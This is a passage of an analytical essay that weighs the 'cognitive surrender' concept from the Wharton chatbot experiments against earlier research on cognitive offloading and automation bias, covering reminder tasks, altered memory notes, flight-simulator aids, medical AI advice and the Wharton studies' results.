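From this position they object that Shaw and Nave's theory fits only one kind of situation, in which someone has a problem, decides to consult a chatbot and gets an answer. AI increasingly works in the background. It ranks search results and filters options, and a smartwatch may tell its wearer they are tired before they have wondered about it.

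Tri-System Theory is less restricted than this suggests. Its autopilot route involves no consultation in the ordinary sense, and Shaw and Nave cite a 2024 paper on System 0 by Chiriatti and co-authors in describing this route. They add in the notes to their diagram that System 3 can process a problem before the person's own thinking begins. The theory's hybrid routes also allow for gradual changes in intuition.

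The objection is much stronger as a criticism of the evidence. Participants in the Wharton experiments had to open a chat window and ask a question to get the AI's help. Shaw told PsyPost that good studies of surrender need a live assistant that people are free to consult or ignore, so that researchers can see whether people open it, what they ask and what they do with the reply. That method will not detect the influence of AI output that people did not ask for.

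"Surrender" also may not be the right word for background influence. If a search engine leaves out a useful page, the user hasn't failed to evaluate an answer, because there was none to evaluate. Missing something because the system didn't show it is closer to an omission error, which automation bias already covers. Applying the term only when people have an answer in front of them limits it, but many people are in that situation every day when they ask a chatbot a question.

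Another of the critics' comparisons seems to rest on a misreading. They cite research by Draxler and colleagues (2024) on the "AI Ghostwriter Effect", in which people don't feel they own a text an AI wrote but still declare themselves its authors. The critics say Shaw and Nave's theory predicts the opposite because it implies that people are aware of deferring. But Shaw and Nave write that users "may not know when or why they have deferred". Loss of awareness is consistent with both theories, so evidence of it doesn't favor either one.

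### Can people surrender to part of themselves?

The critics also think the theory contradicts itself by treating AI as both a third system of the mind and something people can surrender to. To surrender is to give way to something else, and "we don't surrender epistemically to ourselves". So either people cannot surrender to AI, or AI is not part of the mind and "System 3" is the wrong name for it.

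Shaw and Nave can answer most of this from their own text. They say that System 3 "exists outside the self" and that people absorb its outputs without internalising the system itself. Nave said on the call that to surrender means to give control to the AI, which also assumes that the AI is separate from the person, so there is no contradiction in surrendering to it.

But they did invite the confusion by numbering AI in the same series as two systems of the human mind and calling the result a revision of "cognitive architecture". Shaw also told PsyPost that the theory brings AI "into the human cognitive architecture". A reader could easily conclude that System 3 is supposed to be part of the person. The most consistent reading is that the architecture belongs to the person and the AI together.

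Defenders of System 0 acknowledge a similar puzzle about how AI can threaten a person from within if it has become part of that person's mind. They answer that a part of the mind can work against the person's considered aims, as System 1 does when it produces a bias the person would reject on reflection. They say AI differs from System 1 because it joined the mind from outside, like a naturalised citizen who has full citizenship but was not born with it.

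This answer weakens the critics' objection to Shaw and Nave. If part of a mind can work against its owner, the owner can presumably give in to it, as people give in to fear or an old habit. The critics could reply that giving in to fear differs from treating fear as an authority on what is true. That distinction is fair, but it makes the objection much narrower than the slogan that we don't surrender to ourselves.

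The objection is to the theory, and the term can be used without it. Psychologists could drop System 3 and still ask whether people evaluate a chatbot's answers before adopting them.

### What would justify a separate term

In psychology, the jangle fallacy is the assumption that two things differ because they have different names. The educational psychologist Truman Kelley coined the phrase in 1927. One practical result is that people miss research that bears on their question. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2025 paper called *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning among AI-Trained Physicians*. Anyone interested in cognitive surrender would want to read that paper, but might not find it by searching for "cognitive surrender".

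The opposite mistake, the jingle fallacy, is to assume that two things are the same because they share a name. "Surrender" already carries that risk. In March, Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) posted *Cognitive Agency Surrender*, which treats severe automation bias as part of the state it describes, whereas Shaw and Nave contrast cognitive surrender with automation bias. In June, *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) added the term "autonomy surrender".

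A new scientific term is useful if it marks a difference that existing terms miss. Doctors have good reason to separate two illnesses with the same fever if they have different causes, show different signs on closer examination or respond to different treatments. To justify its own term, cognitive surrender would have to differ in at least one of these ways from cognitive offloading, and in at least one from automation bias.

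Shaw and Nave expect surrender to be more likely under time pressure, on complex tasks, and when people know little about the subject, trust AI or want to save effort. These conditions aren't specific to chatbots, since a busy pilot who trusts the autopilot could meet all of them. Fluency is a more promising candidate for a distinct cause, because a chatbot can explain its answer persuasively and a simple warning light can't. Researchers could test this by giving people the same wrong answer either as a bare number or with a smooth explanation, and seeing whether the explanation makes them less likely to check. Even if it does, that might not separate surrender from automation bias. Xu and colleagues also blame fluent answers, which they think people mistake for accurate ones, but they call the result automation bias.

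**Different signs.** Shaw and Nave expect people who surrender to give shorter justifications, rarely override the AI, and feel more confident even when they are wrong. The signs have to be visible from outside because people may not be able to tell whether they are surrendering. The engineer Osmani writes in *Cognitive Surrender* that accepting an AI's output correctly and surrendering to it "feel identical from the inside". Romero (2026), in *A New Wharton Study on AI Warns of a Growing Problem*, suggests this is because AI is usually right, so people convince themselves that they are being careful.

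*Faster Completion, Less Learning* proposes lower retention among students as another sign. It argues that calculators and search engines saved students time without a comparable loss of knowledge because students still did the reasoning, whereas generative AI lets them hand over the reasoning too. That is plausible, but it doesn't require two kinds of behaviour, since students who offload more of a task practise less of it and might learn less in proportion. *PAUSE* (2026), a self-reflection tool for people who use AI, adopts Shaw and Nave's terms but treats offloading and surrender as parts of one spectrum. To show a difference in kind, researchers would need to find an abrupt change, such as a sharp drop in learning once students stop judging the answers.

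So far, the remedies recommended for cognitive surrender and automation bias look much the same. Shaw advised PsyPost's readers to form their own answer first and then use AI to challenge or refine it. Researchers who study decision aids had already tried something similar. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that asking people to decide before they see an AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance. It also reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but help when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. This is a useful warning for Shaw and Nave, who suggest transparent explanations as one way to make users think. The critics recommend better critical thinking, more checking and better-calibrated trust to counter surrender, all of which an expert on automation bias could also recommend.

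Researchers might still find a difference if they looked at how people come to accept a wrong answer. Ann, who copied "10 cents" unread, might do better with a prompt to add up the prices. The same prompt would do little for Bill in the version where he got $1.20 and still deferred to the chatbot, because he needs a reason to trust his own arithmetic. If experiments confirmed this, researchers would have grounds to name the two cases differently, and "surrender" would suit Ann's. But both are commission errors, so the distinction would be between two kinds of automation bias.

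## Earlier experiments on offloading and automation bias

Shaw and Nave contrast cognitive surrender with offloading that is strategic and supervised. Psychologists had already tested both features, mostly with memory tasks. They found that people offload fairly strategically, though they tend to offload too much, and that they supervise the results much less than the contrast implies.

Research on automation bias began in simulated cockpits and later spread to medicine. It is closer to the Wharton work than offloading research is, because researchers in both the automation bias and Wharton studies deliberately gave people wrong advice and counted how often people followed it.

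### Too many reminders

*Framing cognitive offloading in terms of gains or losses* illustrates a common test of offloading, a simple computer game in which participants drag circles to the bottom edge of a box in order. When a circle reaches the edge, it disappears and the next in the sequence appears. Occasionally a new circle starts out in a different colour, which means the participant must later drag it to the edge of that colour. The colour fades to yellow after two seconds, so the participant must remember the instruction until the circle's turn comes. When the rules allow reminders, participants can immediately move the circle next to the correct edge, so that its position shows where it has to go.

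In *Optimal Use of Reminders*, Gilbert, Bird and colleagues (2020) let participants either rely on memory and earn full points for each special circle they got right, or use reminders and earn fewer points per circle. This makes it possible to calculate which option would earn a person more. If someone remembers 6 circles out of 10 unaided, at 10 points each, and all 10 with reminders, memory earns 60 points, so reminders are worth using only if each circle then earns more than 6. A person who accepts reminders at 5 points per circle earns 50, which is 10 fewer than with memory alone.

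Participants used reminders more than this standard justified, even when they could earn money by choosing well. One reason is that people in these studies are generally underconfident about their own memory, as Ball et al. (2022) note in *Individual Differences in Working Memory Capacity Predict Benefits to Memory*. Ball et al. also note that people offload on more trials when the task gets harder or their confidence drops. People therefore respond to relevant factors when deciding whether to offload, but they start from a poor estimate of what they could do alone.

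Underconfidence doesn't seem to fully explain why people set too many reminders. In *The effect of metacognitive training on confidence and strategic reminder setting*, Engeler and Gilbert (2020) had some participants predict their scores and then told them how accurate the predictions were. The training corrected their underconfidence, but they still set too many reminders. Engeler and Gilbert suggest that people may also want to avoid the effort of remembering. Shaw and Nave list the wish to save effort among the conditions that make surrender likely, so it can't distinguish surrender from offloading.

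Points scored in a single session also don't measure any longer-term harm. *Relying on reminders could be weakening your memory skills* (Setionago, 2026) reports research suggesting that people who rely on reminders may get less chance to learn to remember for themselves.

### The altered list

A person first decides whether to use an outside aid, and later whether to accept what it provides. Philosophers and psychologists call these the selection problem and the endorsement problem. The reminder experiments are about selection. Cognitive surrender is a failure at endorsement, so it is more useful to compare it with what people do when they retrieve information they have offloaded.

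Evan Risko, who wrote the 2016 definition of offloading with Gilbert, tested this by secretly changing people's notes. In *Offloading Memory Leaves Us Vulnerable to Memory Manipulation*, Risko, Kelly and colleagues (2019) played students lists of about 20 unrelated words, one every four seconds, and had them type each word into a computer file. The screen then went dark for 30 seconds while the students counted backwards in sevens. Afterwards, they could consult the file as they wrote down the words they had heard, and they rated how confident they were that each word had been on the list.

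Three rounds went normally. In the fourth, a researcher added a word to the file while the screen was dark. All 72 students in the first experiment copied the extra word onto their answer sheets. When it was in the middle of the list, they were on average 79% confident that they had heard it, compared with 89% for the real words. When it was at the top, their confidence was only 46%.

The researchers then told the students that a word might have been added and asked them to pick it out. Only 28% identified it when it was in the middle, and 53% did when it was at the top. Everyone who chose wrongly picked a word they had heard a few minutes before.

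Of the 36 students whose extra word was at the top, 17 wrote it down but gave it a confidence of zero. They may have thought they were supposed to copy the whole file, and copying one more word took almost no effort. People in other experiments may also type answers they don't accept, so counting typed answers can overstate how many people believed them.

For this reason, Risko and colleagues dropped the copying in their third experiment. They showed 120 students the words one at a time, with the file still available, and asked whether each had been on the list. The students accepted the added word 78% of the time. In a later test without the file, they accepted only about 4% of completely new words. The added word had seemed familiar, or at least credible, because it was in their own typed notes.

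The added word also affected what participants remembered afterwards. In the second experiment, 40 students took a surprise memory test without their files. They said 60% of the time that the added word had been on the list, which was statistically indistinguishable from the 66% for words that really had been. In the third experiment, participants accepted the added word less often, just under half the time, compared with 70% for words that had been on the list.

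Students in the third experiment took about 1.6 seconds to accept an added word in the middle of the list, compared with 1.1 seconds for an original word in the same position. This is a faint sign that they briefly doubted the added word but accepted it anyway, although the difference was only marginal in one of the two analyses.

The narrow definition of offloading requires people to evaluate what the tool returns. Most of these students did little evaluation, yet Risko and his colleagues still call this offloading. The distinction between offloading and surrender therefore seems to depend partly on how well people use the tool.

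The students had good reason to trust a file they had typed less than a minute earlier. They could check it only against their memory, and earlier research had found that people remember information less well when they expect it to be stored somewhere. In the bat-and-ball problem, by contrast, anyone can check the chatbot's answer using the prices on the screen. An experiment that gave people wrong advice and reliable contrary evidence at the same time is a better guide to that situation.

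### The 1999 flight experiment

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested automation bias in an experiment published in 1999 as *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* Skitka describes it in detail in her NASA report. Eighty students each flew eight trials on a simplified flight display, each lasting a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also watched four gauges and a map, and had to press the right button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their plane passed a marker.

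Half the students had the automated aid to announce these events, and the other half faced the same events without it. Students with the aid knew that it could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always correct. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction on another six.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, out of the 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
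| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | There were none to follow |
| Correct responses, out of the 88 events that the aid got right | 83.03 (94%) | 71.85 (82%) |
| Correct responses, out of all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The omission errors show the aid's effect most clearly, because both groups faced identical events. Students without an aid almost never missed these events, while students used to the aid's alerts missed two in five when it gave none.

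No such comparison is possible for commission errors, because people without the aid had no wrong instructions to follow. The rate is still striking, because the students with the aid knew that the gauges were always right and had them on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of these students followed all six wrong instructions.

The aid still helped its users overall. They gained about 11 correct responses on the events it handled properly, which was more than they lost on the other 12 events. A worse aid could easily have lowered their total.

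The students who used the aid underestimated its reliability, so an inflated opinion of it doesn't explain their errors. It was 94% reliable both in announcing events and in giving instructions, but they put both figures at only about 82% and followed it anyway. Their opinions did matter somewhat, as students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors of both kinds.

The students also rated how far they agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map. Those who agreed more strongly made more errors, with a correlation of .44 for omission errors and .66 for commission errors. This is only a correlation among 39 students, who answered after the flights and may have been explaining their own mistakes. Still, Shaw and Nave include handing over responsibility in their definition of surrender, and it appears in this study of automation bias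 from more than 25 years ago.

There is less evidence that the aid saved effort. Students with the aid rated the task as equally difficult and said they tried just as hard. They also did no better at keeping the symbol on its target, as they might have if the aid had freed some of their attention.

Skitka nevertheless thought effort was part of the explanation. In Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), which covered the experiment, she said that "people like to take short cuts". The article also gives three social explanations. People try less hard when they share a task, they feel less responsible for the result, and they tend to obey authorities, which may include a computer that seems to know more than they do. The last explanation is close to the epistemic deference that critics of the Wharton paper have in mind.

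### Failing to look and failing to believe

To find out whether the students had ignored the gauges or discounted them, Skitka gave people written scenarios that presented both sources. In one, the gauges at a nuclear power plant show that the reactor is overheating, while the computer reports that all systems are fine. Participants read how reliable each source was and what a mistake could cost, then chose whether to shut the reactor down. Each person made 18 such choices. Similar scenarios involved an aeroplane and a car.

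The preference for automation disappeared. The average in the reactor scenario was 0.04 on a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer). People generally followed the more reliable source, though they also tended to act when only one source called for it, especially if doing nothing might be dangerous. Skitka concluded that the flight students had mostly failed to look at the gauges.

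This suggests that Ann, who copied "10 cents" unread, is more typical of automation bias than the version of Bill who worked out $1.20 and still deferred to the chatbot. I don't think this settles the question, though, because the scenarios gave each source's reliability as a percentage, which makes it unusually easy to choose between them. Also, in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick traced commission errors both to neglected information and to a belief that the aid had better judgment.

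Later experiments with automated aids pointed to a third possibility, that people look at the contrary reading without taking it in. Someone who is already sure what a gauge will show might glance at it because procedure requires it, and to an observer they would seem to be checking it.

In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that automation bias and complacency overlap, and that attention is central to both. Researchers had usually studied automation bias as an error in decision-making, separately from complacency, which is poor monitoring of an automated system. An operator with several things to do gives less attention to whatever the machine seems to be handling, and so may not notice a failure or take in evidence that the machine's advice is wrong. Whether this happens depends on the person, the situation and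 the system. Parasuraman and Manzey found it in experts as well as novices, and concluded that practice alone does not eliminate complacency.

Their account fits the flight task well, since the joystick needed constant attention, but it fits the bat-and-ball problem less well. Someone answering one short question in their own time has nothing else to monitor, so competing work can't explain why they don't check the chatbot's answer. They could still stop paying attention because the problem seems to be solved. Surrender would then be a case of the same process without the workload. There is some precedent for this. As Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) note in *Stuck on Suggestions*, researchers have also found automation bias in single-task settings, perhaps because the automated output was hard to verify.

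Alberdi et al. (2009) warn against reading too much into a failure to respond. They argue that people often blame complacency for errors that come from complicated decisions under uncertainty. How someone uses a computer's help in such decisions depends on the case, their skill and the design of the tool. A person who relies on an alarm that is nearly always right may miss something when it fails, even if they were not careless.

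### Pilots, partners and people who must answer for their decisions

Automation bias has been found in professional pilots as well as in students, who took part for course credit and had little at stake. Aviation Today describes trials in which pilots flew a simulated route from Los Angeles to San Francisco, using displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. During the preparation, the researchers reminded them that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire. When the alert system falsely signaled a fire, virtually every pilot shut the engine down. Afterwards, the pilots wrote on a questionnaire that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

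In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues report an experiment with airline-style simulators in which pilots sometimes "remembered" seeing cues that they expected but that had not been there. The pilots knew the right procedure and could have followed it, but their memories may also have misled them. A pilot who responds to a fire alert and wrongly remembers a second sign of fire will not think he relied on the alert alone. Anyone who asks people afterwards whether they checked an AI's answer faces the same difficulty.

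In that study the researchers also told some pilots that they would have to account for their performance, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. Careful people may feel more accountable, so the correlation does not show that feeling accountable made them careful.

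Accountability worked better with students than with pilots. In a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer automation-related errors. Professional pilots may have benefited less because they already expect to answer for what they do. If so, accountability should help most where people have had none, such as in an online study that pays a flat fee.

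Skitka tested other safeguards with 144 students, who flew alone or in pairs. Some learned in the usual training that they could check the aid's instructions, while others learned that they must. A third group learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid both. Half of the crews also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid.

Neither a second crew member nor the word "Verify" made a difference to either type of error, and telling students that they must check didn't significantly help. Only training about the errors themselves had an effect. It cut the average number of wrong instructions that students followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but didn't reduce omission errors. The experiment gives little reason to expect much from the warnings to double-check answers that are now common beneath chatbot windows. The training result is more encouraging, although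 even the trained students followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions.

### From cockpits to tumour slides

Medicine is now one of the main fields for studying automation bias, because doctors increasingly see a computer's suggestion alongside a scan or slide. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues found that wrong suggestions from a supposed AI made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms. The least experienced were the most likely to follow the suggestions. But experience may not help with every kind of error, since Mosier and her colleagues had found that experienced pilots were more prone to omissions.

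The most recent of these experiments is from pathology. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 trained experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 images of stained tissue. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimates to help them. In each session they had limited time for half of the images.

The AI improved the experts' accuracy overall, but it also led to automation bias, which the researchers defined as an expert switching from a correct answer reached alone to a wrong one after seeing wrong advice. They put the rate at about 7%, within the 6% to 11% that earlier studies had found in other medical specialties. Time pressure did not make these switches more frequent, but it did make the estimates less accurate.

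The 7% in the pathology experiment and the 65% in the flight experiment measure different things, so they don't show that experts are nine times as careful as students. The flight figure counts every wrong instruction that students followed, while the pathology figure counts only cases where wrong advice replaced an expert's correct judgment. The pathology figure is the stricter measure of harm because it relies on a record of each expert's judgment without the advice. Few chatbot experiments record how the same person would answer the same question alone.

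Percentages also allow researchers to measure partial reliance. A common measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 40%, sees the AI's estimate of 60% and settles on 50%, the weight is (50 − 40) ÷ (60 − 40), or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier research in which people typically moved about 30% of the way towards advice, and a study of AI-assisted cancer risk assessment in which family doctors moved 54% of the way.

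The measure can't be calculated when the first estimate and the advice are identical, because the formula then divides by zero. Rosbach's team therefore used a statistical model to estimate how much each contributed to the final answer. The expert's own estimate counted slightly more than the AI's, even under time pressure, which increased the AI's influence.

The researchers call this anchoring bias, meaning undue influence from a piece of information a person has seen. I'm not sure the word "bias" is justified. They cite the view that it is generally rational to go about halfway towards well-intentioned, independent advice, and these experts did roughly that. The results show more clearly that experts blend an AI's judgment with their own than that they do so badly.

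The experts with more experience relied less on the AI, as did those with more confidence in the estimates they made alone. Those with more confidence in the estimates they made with the AI relied on it more. Perhaps confident people accepted more advice, or perhaps accepting it made them confident. Shaw and Nave expect higher confidence to be a sign of surrender, but given this pattern, it could equally be a sign of ordinary automation bias.

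The International AI Safety Report 2026 describes automation bias as a tendency to trust AI outputs without enough scrutiny, which is very close to Shaw and Nave's description of surrender. It cites an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions. They were less likely to correct its errors when a correction took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI.

The 2025 trial with AI-trained physicians, which the same report cites, used advice from a real chatbot. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI. Half received correct advice from ChatGPT on six written cases, while the others received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six. The doctors given the flawed advice scored about 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with about 85% for the others. Doctors trained in AI were evidently still misled by its errors, but the trial had no untrained group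 to show how much the training helped.

### Deciding first, and making it cheap to check

In experiments up to about 2021, giving people explanations of an AI system's answers generally failed to reduce over-reliance and sometimes made it worse, apparently because simply having an explanation made people more trusting. Designers had hoped that people who could see why a system gave an answer would notice when the reasons were bad.

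In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested what they called cognitive forcing functions, features that interrupt quick acceptance of an AI's answer. Participants judged the nutritional content of meals from photographs. In one version, they had to make their own decision before seeing the AI's answer. In the others, they had to wait for the answer or ask for it.

People followed fewer wrong recommendations with these features than with ordinary explanations. But as Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) point out in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, they also followed fewer correct ones. Participants did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, which is an obstacle for any company that wants people to use its product. The features also gave less help to people with a low need for cognition, who most needed a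 push to think.

Deciding first can cause people to neglect good advice as well as bad. In experiments from the late 1990s, people who saw an automated aid's decision only after giving their own often underused it. They may have seen little reason to change an answer they had already committed to. Whether this helps or hurts would depend on the quality of the advice.

Vasconcelos and colleagues asked why explanations had failed in earlier studies. They argued that those explanations took about as much work to check as the task itself. If an AI answers a question about a passage and explains its answer in another passage, reading the explanation saves no effort. On this view, people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, perhaps without being aware of it, and often decide not to check.

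In five studies, 731 people had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. When the maze was easy, participants followed wrong suggestions about equally often with and without an explanation. As the mazes got harder, solving them alone took more effort but checking the explanation did not, and explanations began to reduce over-reliance. Explanations that were easier to follow helped more. In another study, participants relied less on wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them more money.

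Checking an AI's answer is worthwhile if p × v is greater than c, where p is the chance that the answer is wrong, v is the value of correcting a wrong answer, and c is the effort of a check that would catch the error. Suppose it takes five seconds to check the price of the ball. A person who checks every answer spends 500 seconds for each error they find if the chatbot is wrong once in 100 answers, but only 10 seconds if it is wrong half the time.

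People act on the p they expect, which may be far from the real one. If they expect it to be tiny, uncritical acceptance can be as strategic as setting a reminder. This complicates the distinction between offloading as strategic and surrender as not strategic.

These findings came from simulated systems that gave a single answer, and using them differs from conversing with a modern chatbot. But the general advice has lasted, and *Trusting the Tool* repeated it in 2026.

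### What to expect from a chatbot that is wrong half the time

These experiments suggest that if a chatbot gave people the tempting wrong answer on half of a set of reasoning problems, most of those who consulted it would follow it when it was wrong. The flight students followed their aid 65% of the time when it was wrong, even though they knew it was fallible and the screen showed evidence against it. The chatbot's users would not be warned that it could be wrong, and they would see nothing to contradict its answer until they worked through the problem themselves.

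The wrong answer would also match most people's first hunch. A flight student who glanced at the gauges would see a conflict, but someone who has just thought of 10 cents would find the chatbot agreeing. The scenario experiments suggest that people choose sensibly between two sources when they can see both, but here the second source is a calculation they have not yet done.

The rates from the flight experiment allow a rough forecast of how people would score with a chatbot. Students responded correctly to 94% of the events that the aid got right, and followed 65% of its wrong instructions, which leaves at most 35% correct. If people solving puzzles followed a chatbot at the same rates, and it was right half the time, they would score no more than about 65% overall. Participants typically get about half of these puzzles right without AI, so the chatbot could raise the average slightly while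 making people much worse on the puzzles it got wrong. The estimate is crude because it assumes that adults solving puzzles follow advice at the same rate as students watching gauges, and that everyone consults the chatbot every time.

Whether people would rely on the chatbot less as the session went on depends on what they could learn about its accuracy. The flight students could compare the aid with their gauges and knew that it made mistakes. Someone who trusts the chatbot, doesn't check its answers and never hears which were wrong has no reason to trust it less.

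The older experiments suggest that people who trust the chatbot less, have more confidence in their own ability or enjoy effortful thinking would override it more often. People would probably also follow it less if they were paid for correct answers, as happened in the mazes, or held accountable for accuracy. None of these measures eliminated the errors in the older experiments, so people would probably still follow the chatbot sometimes. The Wharton experiments tested payment together with feedback on each answer.

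The literature contains much less evidence on how often people would choose to open the chat window. Skitka's aid announced events whether or not anyone wanted help, and the pathologists saw an estimate beside every image in their second session. Studies of reminders are the most relevant, because participants could choose whether to use them. These studies suggest that people would ask for help more often than they needed it, particularly when problems were hard or they doubted themselves.

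## The three Wharton experiments

Shaw and Nave's participants could ignore the chatbot, and did so on about half of the questions. When they did ask it about a question, they usually entered whatever answer it gave. Time pressure changed this very little. Paying them for correct answers and telling them after each question whether they were right changed it more, but most still followed the chatbot when it was wrong.

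### The common design

Everyone answered the same seven reworded puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a numerical answer. The rewording matters because many people already know the originals, and someone who remembers that the ball in the bat-and-ball puzzle costs 5 cents doesn't need to deliberate or ask for help.

The researchers randomized whether the chatbot would answer each question correctly, so it was wrong in about half of the trials. Its tone did not differ between right and wrong answers.

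After the puzzles, participants answered three questions about their trust in AI and five that measured need for cognition. They then had two minutes to take a 13-question test of fluid intelligence. In Study 1, they also completed a 15-item measure of need for cognitive closure, which means wanting a definite answer and disliking ambiguity.

Shaw and Nave ran Study 1 in a university laboratory, where participants sat in private cubicles. Study 2 combined laboratory participants with people recruited through Prolific, a website that finds volunteers for research, and Study 3 used Prolific alone. The researchers told online participants not to use outside help, but some may have done so anyway, which would make the comparison between having a chatbot and not having one less reliable. Cheating was probably not widespread, though, because without the chatbot, the people in Study 3 who had no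 special incentive scored slightly lower than the laboratory group.

### Study 1: right and wrong advice

Of the 359 people in Study 1, 121 worked without AI and 238 had the chatbot. Those without it got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with it got 71.0% right on accurate trials and 31.5% on faulty ones. Access to a chatbot that gave the right answer therefore raised accuracy by 25 points, and access to one that gave the wrong answer lowered it by 14. (Shaw and Nave's abstract gives the fall as 15.)

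These scores include trials on which people never opened the chat window. They opened it on 54.4% of accurate trials and 52.8% of faulty ones. The two rates should be close, because people couldn't tell the trials apart before asking. After asking, they followed the chatbot 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong, so they did catch some of the errors.

These rates almost reproduce the accuracy scores if we assume that people who left the chat window closed did as well as the group without AI. On accurate trials, the 45.6% of attempts made without asking the chatbot would contribute 0.456 × 45.8, or 20.9 points, and the 54.4% made after asking would contribute 0.544 × 92.7, or 50.4 points. The total is 71.3%, and the actual score was 71.0%. On faulty trials, the same method gives at most 32.3%, and the actual score was 31.5%. The chatbot seems to have changed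 people's scores mainly by supplying answers for them to copy, with little effect on how well they did when they didn't use it.

People with the chatbot averaged about 51% correct across both kinds of trial, about five percentage points more than people without it. The 1999 flight experiment had suggested a similar slight rise, although the chatbot users followed wrong advice more often than the flight students had.

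The average would depend heavily on how often the chatbot was right. If it was right on a share *q* of the puzzles, and people used it as they did in Study 1, their expected score would be

31.5 + 39.5 × *q* per cent.

This equals the unaided score of 45.8% when *q* is about 0.36. A chatbot that was right more often than that would raise the average. One that was right nine times in ten would raise it to about 67%, but people would still do badly on the tenth it got wrong. Nave told Wharton Executive Education that a good AI system "helps you when it's right and doesn't harm you when it's wrong", and a higher average alone does not meet that standard.

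After the puzzles, participants rated their overall confidence in their answers from 0 to 100. The average was 77.0 with the chatbot and 65.3 without it. Confidence rose by about 12 points, while accuracy rose by about five. People who happened to get more faulty trials were not significantly less confident, which is unsurprising because nobody had told them which answers were wrong.

On the call with The Capitol Forum, Nave called lower accuracy and higher confidence the "power couple" of findings, and said that people with wrong advice are "confidently wrong". Study 1 supports the second claim only indirectly, because each person gave a single confidence rating for all their answers, which can't show how sure they were of the wrong ones.

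### Where "80% of the time" comes from

The Next Web reported in June that participants "accepted incorrect AI answers 80% of the time", and its later article *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* repeated the figure in the same form. The figure is correct for Study 1, but both articles omit that it covers only trials where participants consulted the chatbot and it gave a wrong answer.

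In Study 1, participants consulted the chatbot on 52.8% of faulty trials and followed it on 79.8% of those. They therefore gave the chatbot's wrong answer after consulting it on about 42% of all faulty trials (0.528 × 0.798). Shaw described the follow rate to PsyPost as "conditional on chat use; stats from Study 1".

An employer who wants to know how often staff with access to a faulty chatbot will pass on its mistakes needs a figure like the 42%, which includes people who never asked the chatbot and so could not copy it. The 80% is a better guide to how people treat a wrong answer once they have asked the chatbot.

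It is also near the top of the range that Shaw and Nave found. On faulty trials where people consulted the chatbot, they followed it 74.6% of the time in Study 2 without a time limit and 72.3% with one. In Study 3 the rates were 80.0% under ordinary conditions and 57.7% with payment and feedback. Across all the experiments, the rate was 73.2%. Ars Technica's *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* reported this as how often people accepted faulty reasoning, again without mentioning that it covers only trials where they consulted the chatbot.

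In one laboratory experiment, when people asked a chatbot for help with a puzzle and it gave a wrong answer, they gave that same answer about four times in five.

### Study 2: a 30-second limit

Time pressure normally makes people deliberate less and rely more on intuition. Shaw and Nave expected it to make them rely more on the chatbot too. They gave 228 of the 485 people in Study 2 a 30-second countdown for each puzzle and let the other 257 take as long as they liked. Running out of time counted as a wrong answer.

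Each person answered six questions with the chatbot available and one, chosen at random, without it. The unaided score was calculated from everyone's unaided answers combined, as there was no separate group without AI.

People opened the chatbot on 49.9% of trials with the time limit and 53.9% without it, so the limit did not increase use. With the limit, they followed right answers less often (67.4% of the time, compared with 80.3%), perhaps because half a minute is not long to ask a question, read the reply and type an answer. They did not follow wrong answers more often. There was no statistically reliable evidence that the limit changed how well people told good advice from bad.

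Time pressure made people less accurate. On the question without the chatbot, 46.9% of people answered correctly with unlimited time and 32.6% with 30 seconds. On the questions with the chatbot, they got 51.9% and 38.9% right. Rosbach's pathologists had responded similarly to time pressure.

Shaw and Nave found more surrender under time pressure in one of their pooled analyses. It compares people who followed a wrong answer with people who overrode it and solved the puzzle, leaving out those who overrode it but still got the puzzle wrong. The estimate is very imprecise, as the data are compatible with anything from almost no effect to a nearly tenfold rise in the odds of surrender.

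Shaw and Nave also divided participants by how often they opened the chatbot. They called the 170 people who opened it once or never "Independents" and the 315 who opened it at least twice "AI-Users".

| Correct answers in Study 2 | No time limit | 30-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, on the question without the chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Independents | 51.5% | 34.0% |
| AI-Users, accurate trials | 80.0% | 71.3% |
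| AI-Users, faulty trials | 20.4% | 12.1% |

Independents, who mostly never saw the advice, did about equally well on accurate and faulty trials, as expected, so the faulty trials were not simply harder. Among AI-Users, the gap between the two kinds of trial was about 60 points, with or without the limit.

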